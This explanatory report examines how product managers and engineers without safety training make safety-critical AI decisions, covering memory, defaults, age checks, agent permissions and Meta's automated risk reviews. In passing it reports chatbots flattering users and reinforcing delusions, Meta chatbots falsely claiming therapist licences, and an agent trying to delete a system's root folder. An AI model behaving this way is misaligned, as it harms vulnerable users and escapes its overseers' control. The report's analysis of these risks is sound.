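# Safety-critical AI product decisions made by staff without safety training

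## What is a safety-critical product decision, and what would training for it teach?

A safety-critical product decision is a choice about a product's design, launch or operation that can materially change the chance or severity of harm to people. At a company that sells a chatbot, these decisions include what the chatbot remembers about its users, how old a person must be to use it, and what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) may do without asking first. They tend to come up as items on a product plan or as settings that need a value before release, so few of them look like safety decisions at the time.

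Many safety-critical decisions fall to product staff, meaning the product managers, designers and generalist engineers who build and ship a product and whose main job is not safety. A product manager decides what a team works on and in what order. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, place the role between senior leadership and the people who carry out the work, with control over priorities and resources. A generalist engineer works on whatever part of the product needs code, and along the way settles many details that no plan mentions, such as how to word an instruction to the model or what happens when a check fails. Safety specialists, such as security engineers and clinical safety officers, are trained and employed to find, assess or reduce harm.

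*Product Manager, Claude Code*, a job advertisement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an idea of the usual background. The person hired will define a roadmap, prioritise users' requirements and ship improvements. Anthropic wants at least five years in product management and engineering combined, and lists no experience in safety. One advertisement is weak evidence, and a company can train people after hiring them. But the profile is not unusual for the industry. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, previously worked at Dropbox and Instacart, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

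The roles of product manager and engineer also overlap more than they used to. In *Product development in the agentic era*, Yan, a product manager at Anthropic, describes sketching an agent for an unreleased interface and running a working prototype the same afternoon. She writes that a year earlier, much of her work would have depended on slow requests for other teams' time. But such requests also let more people see a design before it runs.

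### The vocabulary, on one feature

Suppose a team plans to give a chatbot memory, so that it carries details from one conversation into the next. The standard terms for what could go wrong come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write product standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. One hazard of memory is that the chatbot stores a user's false belief and treats it as fact in later conversations. If the user then stops taking her medication and ends up in hospital, the damage to her health is the harm.

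Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how many people the hazard reaches, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. For the memory feature, the team would need to estimate how many people with delusional beliefs will use it, how often the chatbot will repeat those beliefs back to them, and how likely a relative or a doctor is to step in. Medical device makers have formal procedures for such estimates, while a chatbot team may have only a rough guess.

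The team can then reduce the risk, and ISO/IEC rank the measures for doing so. Changing the design comes first (for instance, the chatbot stores no beliefs about persecution or special powers). Guards come next, such as a filter that looks for signs of crisis. Information for users comes last, because people may not follow it. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk, and it is never zero. Risk acceptance is the decision that the residual risk is low enough to ship, and a team that ships has made that decision even if nobody wrote it down.

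A launch gate is a review that a product must pass before release and that can stop it. Many required reviews cannot stop a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran on new models at the time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, whereas OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. The memory hazard involves no malicious user, so such gates could easily miss it. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for holding a launch.

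The last term is the A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares how those users behave. Half the users in the test get memory and half don't, and the team compares their ratings and how often they come back. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) calls A/B testing the mantra of internet companies when they decide what to ship.

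### Choices that change the risk

| Choice | What the team settles | How it can change the risk |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions that precede every conversation | A single sentence can alter the chatbot's conduct towards all users at once |
| Memory | What carries over between conversations | A false belief or a crisis can build up over weeks |
| Defaults | The setting people get without choosing | Anyone who never opens the settings lives with it |
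| Age limits | Who gets in, and how the company checks | Minors can reach material meant for adults |
| An agent's permissions | What it may do without asking | A mistaken command can delete or leak data |
| User feedback as a training signal | Whether ratings shape the next version of the model | The model can learn to please people at their expense |
| Success metrics | Which number the team tries to raise | Heavier use counts as success even where it does damage |
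| Launch date | When the product ships, and what is unfinished by then | Known faults reach users |

Only the feedback choice involves changing the model itself, and the others can take effect much faster. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The change was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI described it as an accident in the code, so the product decision behind it, if there was one, was how much review a prompt change should get.

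Feedback works more slowly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses that rate well. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are a plausible signal to add, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this preference is part of why its April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered people. OpenAI also saw memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

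Success metrics influence staff in a similar way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick for the ChatGPT team, and that in October Turley pointed employees to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI argues that people return to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but a return rate doesn't distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the heaviest users, possibly because distress leads people to use a chatbot more.

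In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default permissions process for its coding agent, Claude Code. Developers had previously approved each action, but the new default gives that job to a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. Developers approved 97% of requests, many of them probably by reflex. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked it 89% of the time. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic gains commercially from fewer interruptions. Still, the company tested the hazard directly before changing the default. It also disclosed that the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands,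 and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

To enforce an age limit, a company has to decide how readily its software should judge a user to be under age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since August 2026 the company has placed users in a stricter version of the chatbot if they give an age of 13 to 17 or its software judges them to be under 18. If the software is too lenient, teenagers get the adult version, but making it too strict puts adults in the teen version and leads them to complain. An earlier version of the software reportedly misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time at some points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that error rate could misclassify about 12 million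 of them. The error rate also mattered for the planned launch of an erotic mode, which OpenAI had scheduled for the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the mode indefinitely.

Even a protective default leaves some risk. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology. Testers posing as teenagers, on accounts linked to a parent, wrote for up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, and the parent received no alert. A few staged conversations cannot establish a failure rate, but they show that the alerts can fail in the situations they are meant for.

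### Seventy people in a test of 100,000

An ordinary A/B test might miss problems that affect only a small share of users, even when that share amounts to many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people.

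Suppose the memory team tests its feature on 100,000 users picked at random and gives memory to half of them. About 70 of the 100,000 would show such signs in a given week, and about 35 of those would be in the half with memory. If users rate the chatbot from one to five, and all 35 drop their rating from five to one, the average over 50,000 people falls by 35 × 4 / 50,000, or 0.0028 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, chance alone will typically separate the two halves by about 0.006 points, so nobody would notice the drop. The real drop could be even smaller, because a user whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may well give it a five.

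Counting the signs directly would work better, but only for detecting large effects. If memory doubled them, the team would find about 70 cases in the half with memory and 35 in the other, too big a difference to be chance. An increase of a fifth would give 42 cases against 35, which the team could not distinguish from chance, even though across 800 million users it would mean 112,000 more people showing the signs every week. The count is also unreliable. OpenAI points out that when events are this rare, a detector that is right nearly all the time can still flag more healthy people than ill ones.

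Statisticians have worked on the general problem for years. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with zero average effect can still hurt a sizable group, and gives a way to bound that group's size. Bounds are the best available, because each user sees only one version and nobody can observe how they would have fared with the other. Xie and colleagues built a toolkit at Snap that checks whether effects differ by country, device or age. Either method is more informative than an average alone. But a company's user table has no column for psychosis, and a bound would have to be extremely tight to be useful for a group as small as 0.07%.

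All of this illustrates scale but is not evidence that ChatGPT caused the signs. Mental illness exists in every society, so any product with 800 million users will have many ill people among them. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of records from a large US medical centre, put the prevalence of psychosis that worsened in connection with a chatbot at 0.013%, counting only patients with a recorded psychosis diagnosis. The researchers consider this consistent with OpenAI's figure, although the two percentages count different things, and they state that their design cannot establish causation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some mental health professionals think OpenAI's number understates the danger, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

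### Knowledge, method and authority

A product manager who ships the memory feature without looking into any of this may lack one of three things, and the remedy depends on which.

She may not know about the harm. If she has never heard that an agreeable chatbot might reinforce a delusion, she has no reason to look past the ratings. Staff training, which in this report means teaching people rather than training models, can fix that fairly cheaply, but it cannot turn her into a clinician. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its work on such conversations, and even they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. A realistic course would teach her to recognise the problem and escalate the decision to someone with more expertise or authority.

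Or she may lack a method for finding hazards that nobody has told her about. The procedure that ISO/IEC recommend would make a decent syllabus. The team identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones. It writes down the intended use and the misuse that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour, such as treating a homework helper as a therapist. It lists the hazards at each stage of use, estimates the risk of each to the people affected, and reduces any risk that is not tolerable, repeating the process until it is. OpenAI also uses five steps for sensitive conversations, but it starts by mapping types of harm, then measures them, checks the definitions with outside experts, makes changes and measures again. The ISO/IEC order is probably better for a beginner, since it starts from who will use the product and does not require her to know the harms in advance.

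The third possibility is that the employee knows the harm and has a method, but lacks the authority or incentive to act, which training cannot supply. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the erotic mode in January 2026 because it could foster dependency and minors would gain access. The company had already told them it planned to go ahead. It later postponed the launch, saying that it wanted to focus on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part.

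Product managers describe similar limits. Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 of them and surveyed about 300 people in product management roles, and found that uncertainty about what responsible practice required held them back, as did diffused responsibility, where each team assumes another is handling a risk. Some useful steps, like a review within the team, needed no special backing, but audits and delayed launches did. After the right course, the manager of the memory feature could ask for a count of users in crisis or bring in a psychiatrist, but she would need the support of the people above her to hold the release while she waits for the answer.

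## How much of the risk judgment in AI companies falls to product staff?

Nobody appears to have published a count of who makes the safety-critical decisions in AI companies. Such a count would be difficult because teams rarely record rewording a system prompt or picking a default as a safety decision. The closest figure comes from Meta, which would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents that NPR obtained (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*).

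Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, in the March 2026 post *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. If the number is 20,000 and 90% of projects go ahead without a human reviewer by default, that would be 18,000 projects a year. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the review count and the 90% figure are almost a year apart and may not cover the same kinds of review.

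For other companies, the evidence consists of published rules and press reports about who answers to whom. It suggests that product staff make most safety-critical decisions, while executives keep the ones that look most dangerous or matter most to the business.

### Catastrophic risks go to the top

The leading labs have written rules for the gravest dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees this process and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's management makes the final decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework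 to assess advanced AI capabilities*, so executives decide whether to accept even the gravest risks.

One person also runs the process day to day. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It filled the post early in 2026. In May the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

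Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, also concerns catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defines as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds include one for models that could significantly help a person with undergraduate science training make chemical or biological weapons, and one for models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic publishes reports on whether the benefits of its models justify such risks.

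Anthropic's governance has changed several times. Versions of its policy up to 2.2 provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, and staff could report breaches to that officer anonymously. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request outside review of the risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). Google DeepMind's comparable document, the Frontier Safety Framework, covers severe risks from its most capable models.

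A feature like the chatbot memory in the last section would probably not trigger any of these rules, because the thresholds depend on what a model can do, and memory doesn't make a model better at designing a pathogen. Anthropic has a channel for employees' informal questions about possible breaches of its policy, but a product manager who worries that memory will feed delusions is not reporting a breach. Anthropic acknowledges that catastrophic risks are not the only important ones, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. But a usage policy mostly covers what customers may do with a model, and research can inform the choice of a default without assigning that choice to anyone, so neither is an obvious place to settle who decides on an ordinary product change.

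Senior executives make some product decisions even when no catastrophic risk is involved. OpenAI continued for a time with its erotic mode against the unanimous advice of its wellbeing advisers, which is unlikely to have been one product manager's choice. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg largely ignored staff who objected to giving minors access to chatbots capable of romantic role-play, according to reporting cited in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for EPIC, an American privacy group. But both cases involved prominent features that had obvious commercial value and had already drawn objections. Chief executives are unlikely to spend much time on smaller decisions, such as how many weeks a chatbot should remember a conversation.

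### Meta's questionnaire

Meta's procedure for ordinary changes is the best known, because of the leaked documents. For years, its risk assessors checked whether new features could, for example, violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. Product teams could not send an update to billions of users until the assessors approved it. Meta's 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission also gave it a legal reason to review products for privacy.

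The new process began to replace the old one in the spring of 2025. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and lists requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team wants more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and Allyn and Bond report that the product teams decide whether to ask for it.

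Although software gives the verdict, the team still chooses what to put in the form, decides whether the project needs a human reviewer, and later judges whether its own work satisfies the requirements. Suppose the memory team describes its feature as "saves details from past chats to personalise answers". The description is accurate and would probably produce sensible privacy requirements, such as a button for deleting memories. But if nobody on the team has heard of chatbots reinforcing delusions, their answers may give no hint of that risk, and they will see no reason to call it new. A rule that sends novel risks to experts works only if someone recognises that they are novel. A good questionnaire could include direct questions about vulnerable users, and a capable AI system might identify the problem unprompted, so the outcome depends heavily on details that Meta has not published.

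Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected to the plan partly because of who would be answering the questions. "Most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts," Krieger told NPR, adding that privacy is neither the focus of their jobs nor what the company mainly rewards. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, among other things, so even an engineer who understands the privacy risks has a reason to describe a project in a way that gets it through quickly. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Krieger did think automation could streamline the reviews. The criticism draws on older forms of self-assessment, because Krieger left before the new system existed.

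Other former employees were divided over the plan. One former executive, speaking anonymously, expected more launches with less scrutiny and opposition, and therefore more harm. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought automated flags could cut out duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need them, along with people to check the system.

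Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it still used human expertise for novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no human had assessed. But the documents show that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts can be true, since many changes to a teenager's account are trivial. Someone still has to decide which changes are low-risk, though, and under the 2025 plan that decision starts from what the product team writes.

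The plan also made an exception for the European Union. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would remain responsible for decisions and oversight for products and user data there. Allyn and Bond point to the EU's rules for online platforms, including the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly. If those rules are the reason, the amount of human judgment Meta applies to a feature depends partly on where its users live. But the announcement does not show that a person in Dublin reviews every change.

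By March 2026 Meta was describing the system differently. Protti writes that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy, oversee it continuously and focus on the most novel and consequential problems.

| Step | Before 2025 | Plan in the 2025 documents | Meta's account of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the project | Experts often spent hours gathering information and completing forms | The product team fills in a questionnaire | AI fills in key documents in advance and scans proposals |
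| First verdict | Human assessors | An automated system, usually at once | AI, in most cases |
| Expert attention | The default before release | New risks, or when the team asks | Checks on accuracy, plus novel and high-impact cases |

The 2026 version relies less on what product staff choose to write down. According to Protti, the system scans product proposals for problems and gaps in the code while engineers are still working, and suggests fixes for experts to review. That should catch a team that forgets to mention storing location data. It might not help with delusions, because the code for storing a memory looks the same whatever the user believes. Engineers may also stop reading documents that software has filled in for them, much as developers using Claude Code seem to have approved requests by reflex.

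The two accounts disagree mostly about how often experts check decisions. Protti gives neither the share of first passes that experts check nor an error rate. Experts might be able to check every one, since Meta is a large company and 20,000 reviews a year is about 80 per working day. But Protti also writes that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default", which is close to the 2025 plan. An expert who samples finished decisions can improve the system for later projects, but may be too late for a feature that has just been released.

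Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji go further and argue that AI is unsuited to the job altogether. They say an AI system can only repeat patterns from earlier risk assessments, so it will miss new risks and adopt whatever tolerance for harm Meta has shown before. The first claim is too strong, since a language model can draw on incidents and research from far outside Meta's files. The second would be a serious problem if Meta trained its system on past approvals, but they assume this rather than show it. They also report that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved rules allowing chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, so a return to human review would not by itself prevent such decisions.

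### OpenAI moves its safety staff closer to research

OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation also raises the question of whom a product team can turn to when it does recognise a risk. On 10 July, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the company was merging its safety and research organisations. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

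Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) quotes a statement to Wired in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the company's reasons for the reorganization. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. If that happens, product staff will work with safety specialists more often and make fewer of these judgments alone.

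In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the two sides agree that senior staff within existing teams each take a subject, but disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together, although by OpenAI's account Jain does.

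Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July after less than a year. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, a person familiar with the role said she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced. A spokesperson said that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams build ethical considerations into model development.

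Bakalar had made a similar point at a conference, saying that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that an AI developer should never have one person as its moral centre. But her own job was to lead the ethics work. A company can reasonably ask every engineer to think about ethics and still employ someone to answer the hard questions, just as a hospital expects all its staff to wash their hands and also employs an infection specialist.

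Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that several other people with safety responsibilities left in the same period, including Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. The work went mostly to research leaders, and the departures are not evidence that product staff took over their decisions. But a product manager may now find it harder to know whom to ask. OpenAI's statement on ethics refers to the teams that make models, whereas she decides what a finished model will remember and for whom. If she assumes that research has dealt with dependency and the researchers assume that the product team will, no one is clearly responsible for it. The reports don't establish that this has happened at OpenAI.

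Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives the general arguments for and against such a merger. A safety team that joins at the end of development arrives after others have made many of the important decisions, but an independent team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make the model more capable. Both points apply to the memory feature. A specialist who joins in the first week can persuade the engineers not to store beliefs about persecution, while one who joins a week before launch may have time only for a filter and a warning. But if the specialist wants to delay the launch, it matters whether her manager is also responsible for the launch date.

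### Companies that build on someone else's model

Most companies with an AI product use a large model that someone else trained. They either rent it from a lab through a programming interface, which lets their software send text to the model and receive its answers, or download it and run it themselves. These companies still make most of the choices listed in the last section, from the system prompt to the launch date.

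There seem to be no good figures on how many of these companies employ a safety specialist. A start-up with ten employees probably has none, and a larger firm may have security engineers or lawyers but nobody who knows about psychological harm. In such a company the product manager or the founder accepts the residual risk. They may have no Safety Advisory Group above them and no equivalent of Meta's risk assessors to consult.

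The lab that supplies the model makes some of the risk judgments. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter some inputs and forbid certain uses in its terms. But it may know little about the finished product. Suppose a small company builds a homework helper for 12-year-olds. The company knows its users' age but may not know how the model behaves after an hour of conversation with a distressed child. The lab may have tested long conversations but might not know that this customer's users are 12, or that the customer has just added memory to the product. Each could reasonably think the other was better placed to find problems.

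Meta's AI Studio is an extreme case, because it lets members of the public create chatbots on Meta's models. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji report that some of these chatbots claimed to be licensed therapists, gave invented licence numbers and promised confidentiality, although Meta's terms allowed the company to use the conversations for training and advertising. The creator of such a chatbot may work alone and not know that therapists need a licence. Meta could block false licence claims across the platform, which seems more promising than relying on every creator to prevent them.

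AI agents that write software make this situation more common inside companies too. Yan, the product manager at Anthropic, built her prototype at a company with many specialists, but the same tools let a product manager at a small firm build a feature and release it to customers without an engineer seeing it first. Problems that even an engineer with no safety training can notice, such as a database open to the whole company, may then be missed.

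Suppose she tells an agent to make the homework helper remember what pupils say. The agent might store every conversation in full, with no expiry date, where any employee can read it. The feature would still work in a demonstration, and she might never learn that there was a decision to make about storage. An agent would probably flag the missing expiry date if she asked it to review the code for privacy problems. A colleague or an automated test might catch the fault before release at a larger company, but at a small one her request for a review may be the only check.

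## How do product managers and engineers judge AI risk?

Most of what researchers know about how product managers and engineers judge AI risk comes from asking them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Researchers therefore have many accounts of what staff worry about, but hardly any observations of what they do when a launch date is close.

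In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not consider fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and some believed it raised no such issues. In more recent studies, participants usually know the issues and can explain why they matter, even if responsible AI (the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar issues) is not their job. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described this shift themselves. But Deng and colleagues also found that training and support from employers had not kept up. A developer may know that chatbots can harm people without knowing how to check whether hers does.

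### What people in product roles report

Smith and colleagues asked 303 people in product-related jobs which difficulties they or their team had faced in using generative AI responsibly. The most common was lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like, at 76.6%, followed by lack of resources or tools at 46.2%, lack of training at 39.3% and lack of incentives at 37.0%.

The first figure reflects uncertainty about what responsible practice consists of more than confusion about whose job it is. Only 17.2% were unclear about what was expected of their own role. An interviewee called Jae (the names are pseudonyms) said people don't know what to test, or why they need to test at all. The first figure may also be slightly too high. Another 27.4% of respondents ticked "none", which brings the total to 104%, so at least 12 people ticked both answers unless there is an error in the data. Dropping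 12 such answers would still leave about 73%.

A bigger problem is that the sample mixes people who ship chatbots with people who use one to write advertisements. Respondents qualified if they worked at an organisation that used or developed generative AI. Only 49% were product managers, while 24% worked in product marketing and about 8% each were designers and engineers. Only a fifth worked in information technology. The survey is therefore probably better evidence about ordinary office use than about launching AI products.

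The 25 interviewees are a closer match for this question, since all had product management titles and 80% worked in tech. But they were volunteers, all based in the United States, and the researchers found some of them through a large Californian technology company and referrals. Smith writes in *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use* that Google supported the research.

Incentives seem to matter more to respondents than fear. Only 19% said their organisation had clear incentives for using generative AI responsibly. They rated business pressure, such as speed to market, at an average of 3.7 out of 5 as an obstacle, compared with 2.6 for worry about being labelled a troublemaker. Jae said promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". But although about 80% lacked clear incentives, only 37% complained about it, so many apparently don't see the lack as a difficulty.

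### How much leaders' commitment seems to matter

Smith and colleagues also looked for conditions associated with responsible practice. Respondents whose leaders had spoken up for responsible AI worked with responsible AI specialists more often, by a factor of 3.72, and tested for bias more often, by a factor of 2.38. These figures are probably odds ratios, the usual result when a regression predicts a yes-or-no answer. If so, they compare odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) rather than probabilities.

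If 20% of people without committed leaders work with responsible-AI colleagues, their odds of having such colleagues are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.72 gives odds of 0.93 for people with committed leaders, which is a probability of 0.93 / 1.93, or about 48%. They would therefore be 2.4 times as likely to have such colleagues, not 3.7 times.

The 20% starting point is only an illustration. Starting from 5%, the probability would rise to about 16%, which is 3.3 times as high. These calculations ignore any other factors in the regression. For bias testing, if 30% test without committed leaders, then about 50% test with them. That would still be a large difference, and it would take little effort to bring about if leaders' statements cause it.

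It is unclear what explains the association between leaders' commitments to responsible AI and employees' work with responsible-AI staff. Large technology companies are probably more likely both to make such commitments and to employ such staff, so company size could explain much of it. People who work with those staff may also be more likely to hear what their leaders have promised. One interviewee, Danny, had to search Google during the interview when asked about his company's principles for responsible AI. In a survey, someone like him might answer that his employer had none. Comparing the same teams before and after their leaders make a commitment would give much better evidence than a single survey.

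### How far a gatekeeper's power goes

Smith and colleagues call product managers gatekeepers because these managers help decide whether and how ethical considerations go into a product. A gatekeeper can block a product, but the actions their interviewees described were mostly small.

Some interviewees checked a model's output by hand for invented web addresses and company names. Others kept customers' data out of outside models or arranged a review within the team. These steps took little effort, rarely slowed the product down and needed no permission. The researchers asked every interviewee for specific actions, but almost nobody described a bolder one, such as delaying a release. They suggest that occasions for bold action may be rare, that product managers may not be in a position to see them, or that managers may see them but not feel able to act. The interviews are not enough to distinguish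 between these explanations, which call for quite different remedies.

The gatekeeper view draws on earlier research with people who have to ask product managers for help. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Interviewees often said that product managers held the power, since they decided whether there was time and money to test a model for fairness or relabel a faulty dataset. One interviewee, Sam, found product teams friendly, but they would say they had no time because they had to launch.

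However, the same interviewees said that senior leaders set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. Another said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. So a product manager could refuse a request for two more weeks of testing, but probably could not delay the launch by two weeks on her own.

The accounts of ethics workers and product managers are therefore more compatible than they first appear. An ethics worker who needs a product manager's time sees her as a gatekeeper, while she sees herself as working to a deadline somebody else has set. She has more power to skip a check than to stop a release, but her role still matters because a risk can reach users simply because she did nothing about it.

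Both research teams relied on people's descriptions of their own work, and neither watched a launch decision. Ethics staff may remember the refusals best, and product managers may be reluctant to discuss checks they skipped.

### How developers of AI agents rank risks

Asking developers to rank risks shows more about their judgment than asking them to list difficulties. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had built AI agents for users. Each developer first rated how relevant a set of known agent risks was to their product. The researchers then picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them and explained the ranking.

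Fourteen of the 35 prioritized risks to the quality of the agent's work. Thirteen considered whether users would adopt the product, 12 considered how serious a failure in live use would be, and 11 considered the risk of breaking regulations. Nine considered what clients or the business wanted at the time.

These reasons often favor safety. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task correctly only about 60% of the time, unless it catches its own mistakes. A developer who wants the agent to work has to address these errors, which also benefits users. One developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, considered hallucinations intolerable because they could cost users heavily.

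Some harms don't make a product worse in any way that the team would notice. One developer gave low priority to the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust, because that risk came later on the road map. Too much trust doesn't stop an agent from working, and it may even increase use. Developers also said little about job losses or users' privacy, apart from 14 who worried about leaks of company or personal data. Yet jobs and privacy were among the public's main concerns about AI in an earlier survey of around 10,000 people in ten countries. Lee and colleagues think these wider harms seldom came up because developers focused on whether the product was useful and ready to deploy when they looked for risks, not because they were unaware of the harms.

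Uncertainty could make a developer take a risk more seriously. One ranked the leaking of confidential data high because nobody fully understood how to prevent it. Another, more confident developer worried less about agents inventing commands to other software, because the team used an established technique and the developer believed larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". That may have been true for that agent, but such a belief needs to be tested before launch.

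For the second exercise, each developer took one risk that the team had tried to reduce and drew a bow-tie diagram, with the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Suppose the risk is that an agent deletes files it should keep. This is realistic, since IBM's security staff had flagged one participant's agent for trying to find and delete a system's root folder. The causes might include a vague request and a tool with access to every folder. Preventive controls, such as limiting the tool to one folder or asking the user to confirm, go between the causes and the risk. The consequences might be lost work and a system that no longer starts. Protective controls go on that side, and could be backups and an undo function. Someone with no safety background can draw such a diagram in a few minutes and see, for example, that the team has three ways to prevent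 deletion but no backup.

Developers find it harder to know whether the controls work. Thirteen said that mature controls for agents did not exist yet, and ten lacked the means to assess the risk. A developer working on a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Seventeen developers worried that the controls were unreliable, often because a second language model does the checking. Many controls work by restricting what makes an agent useful, and twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance.

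The most common complaint, raised by 22 of the 35, was the engineering work needed to reduce risk. Guardrails add complexity to an already complex system and need maintenance as attacks change. Fifteen saw some risks as another team's responsibility or outside their own job. Nine relied on their own judgment to identify risks because their organisation offered little guidance, and one of them said there were no resources and people had to learn by themselves.

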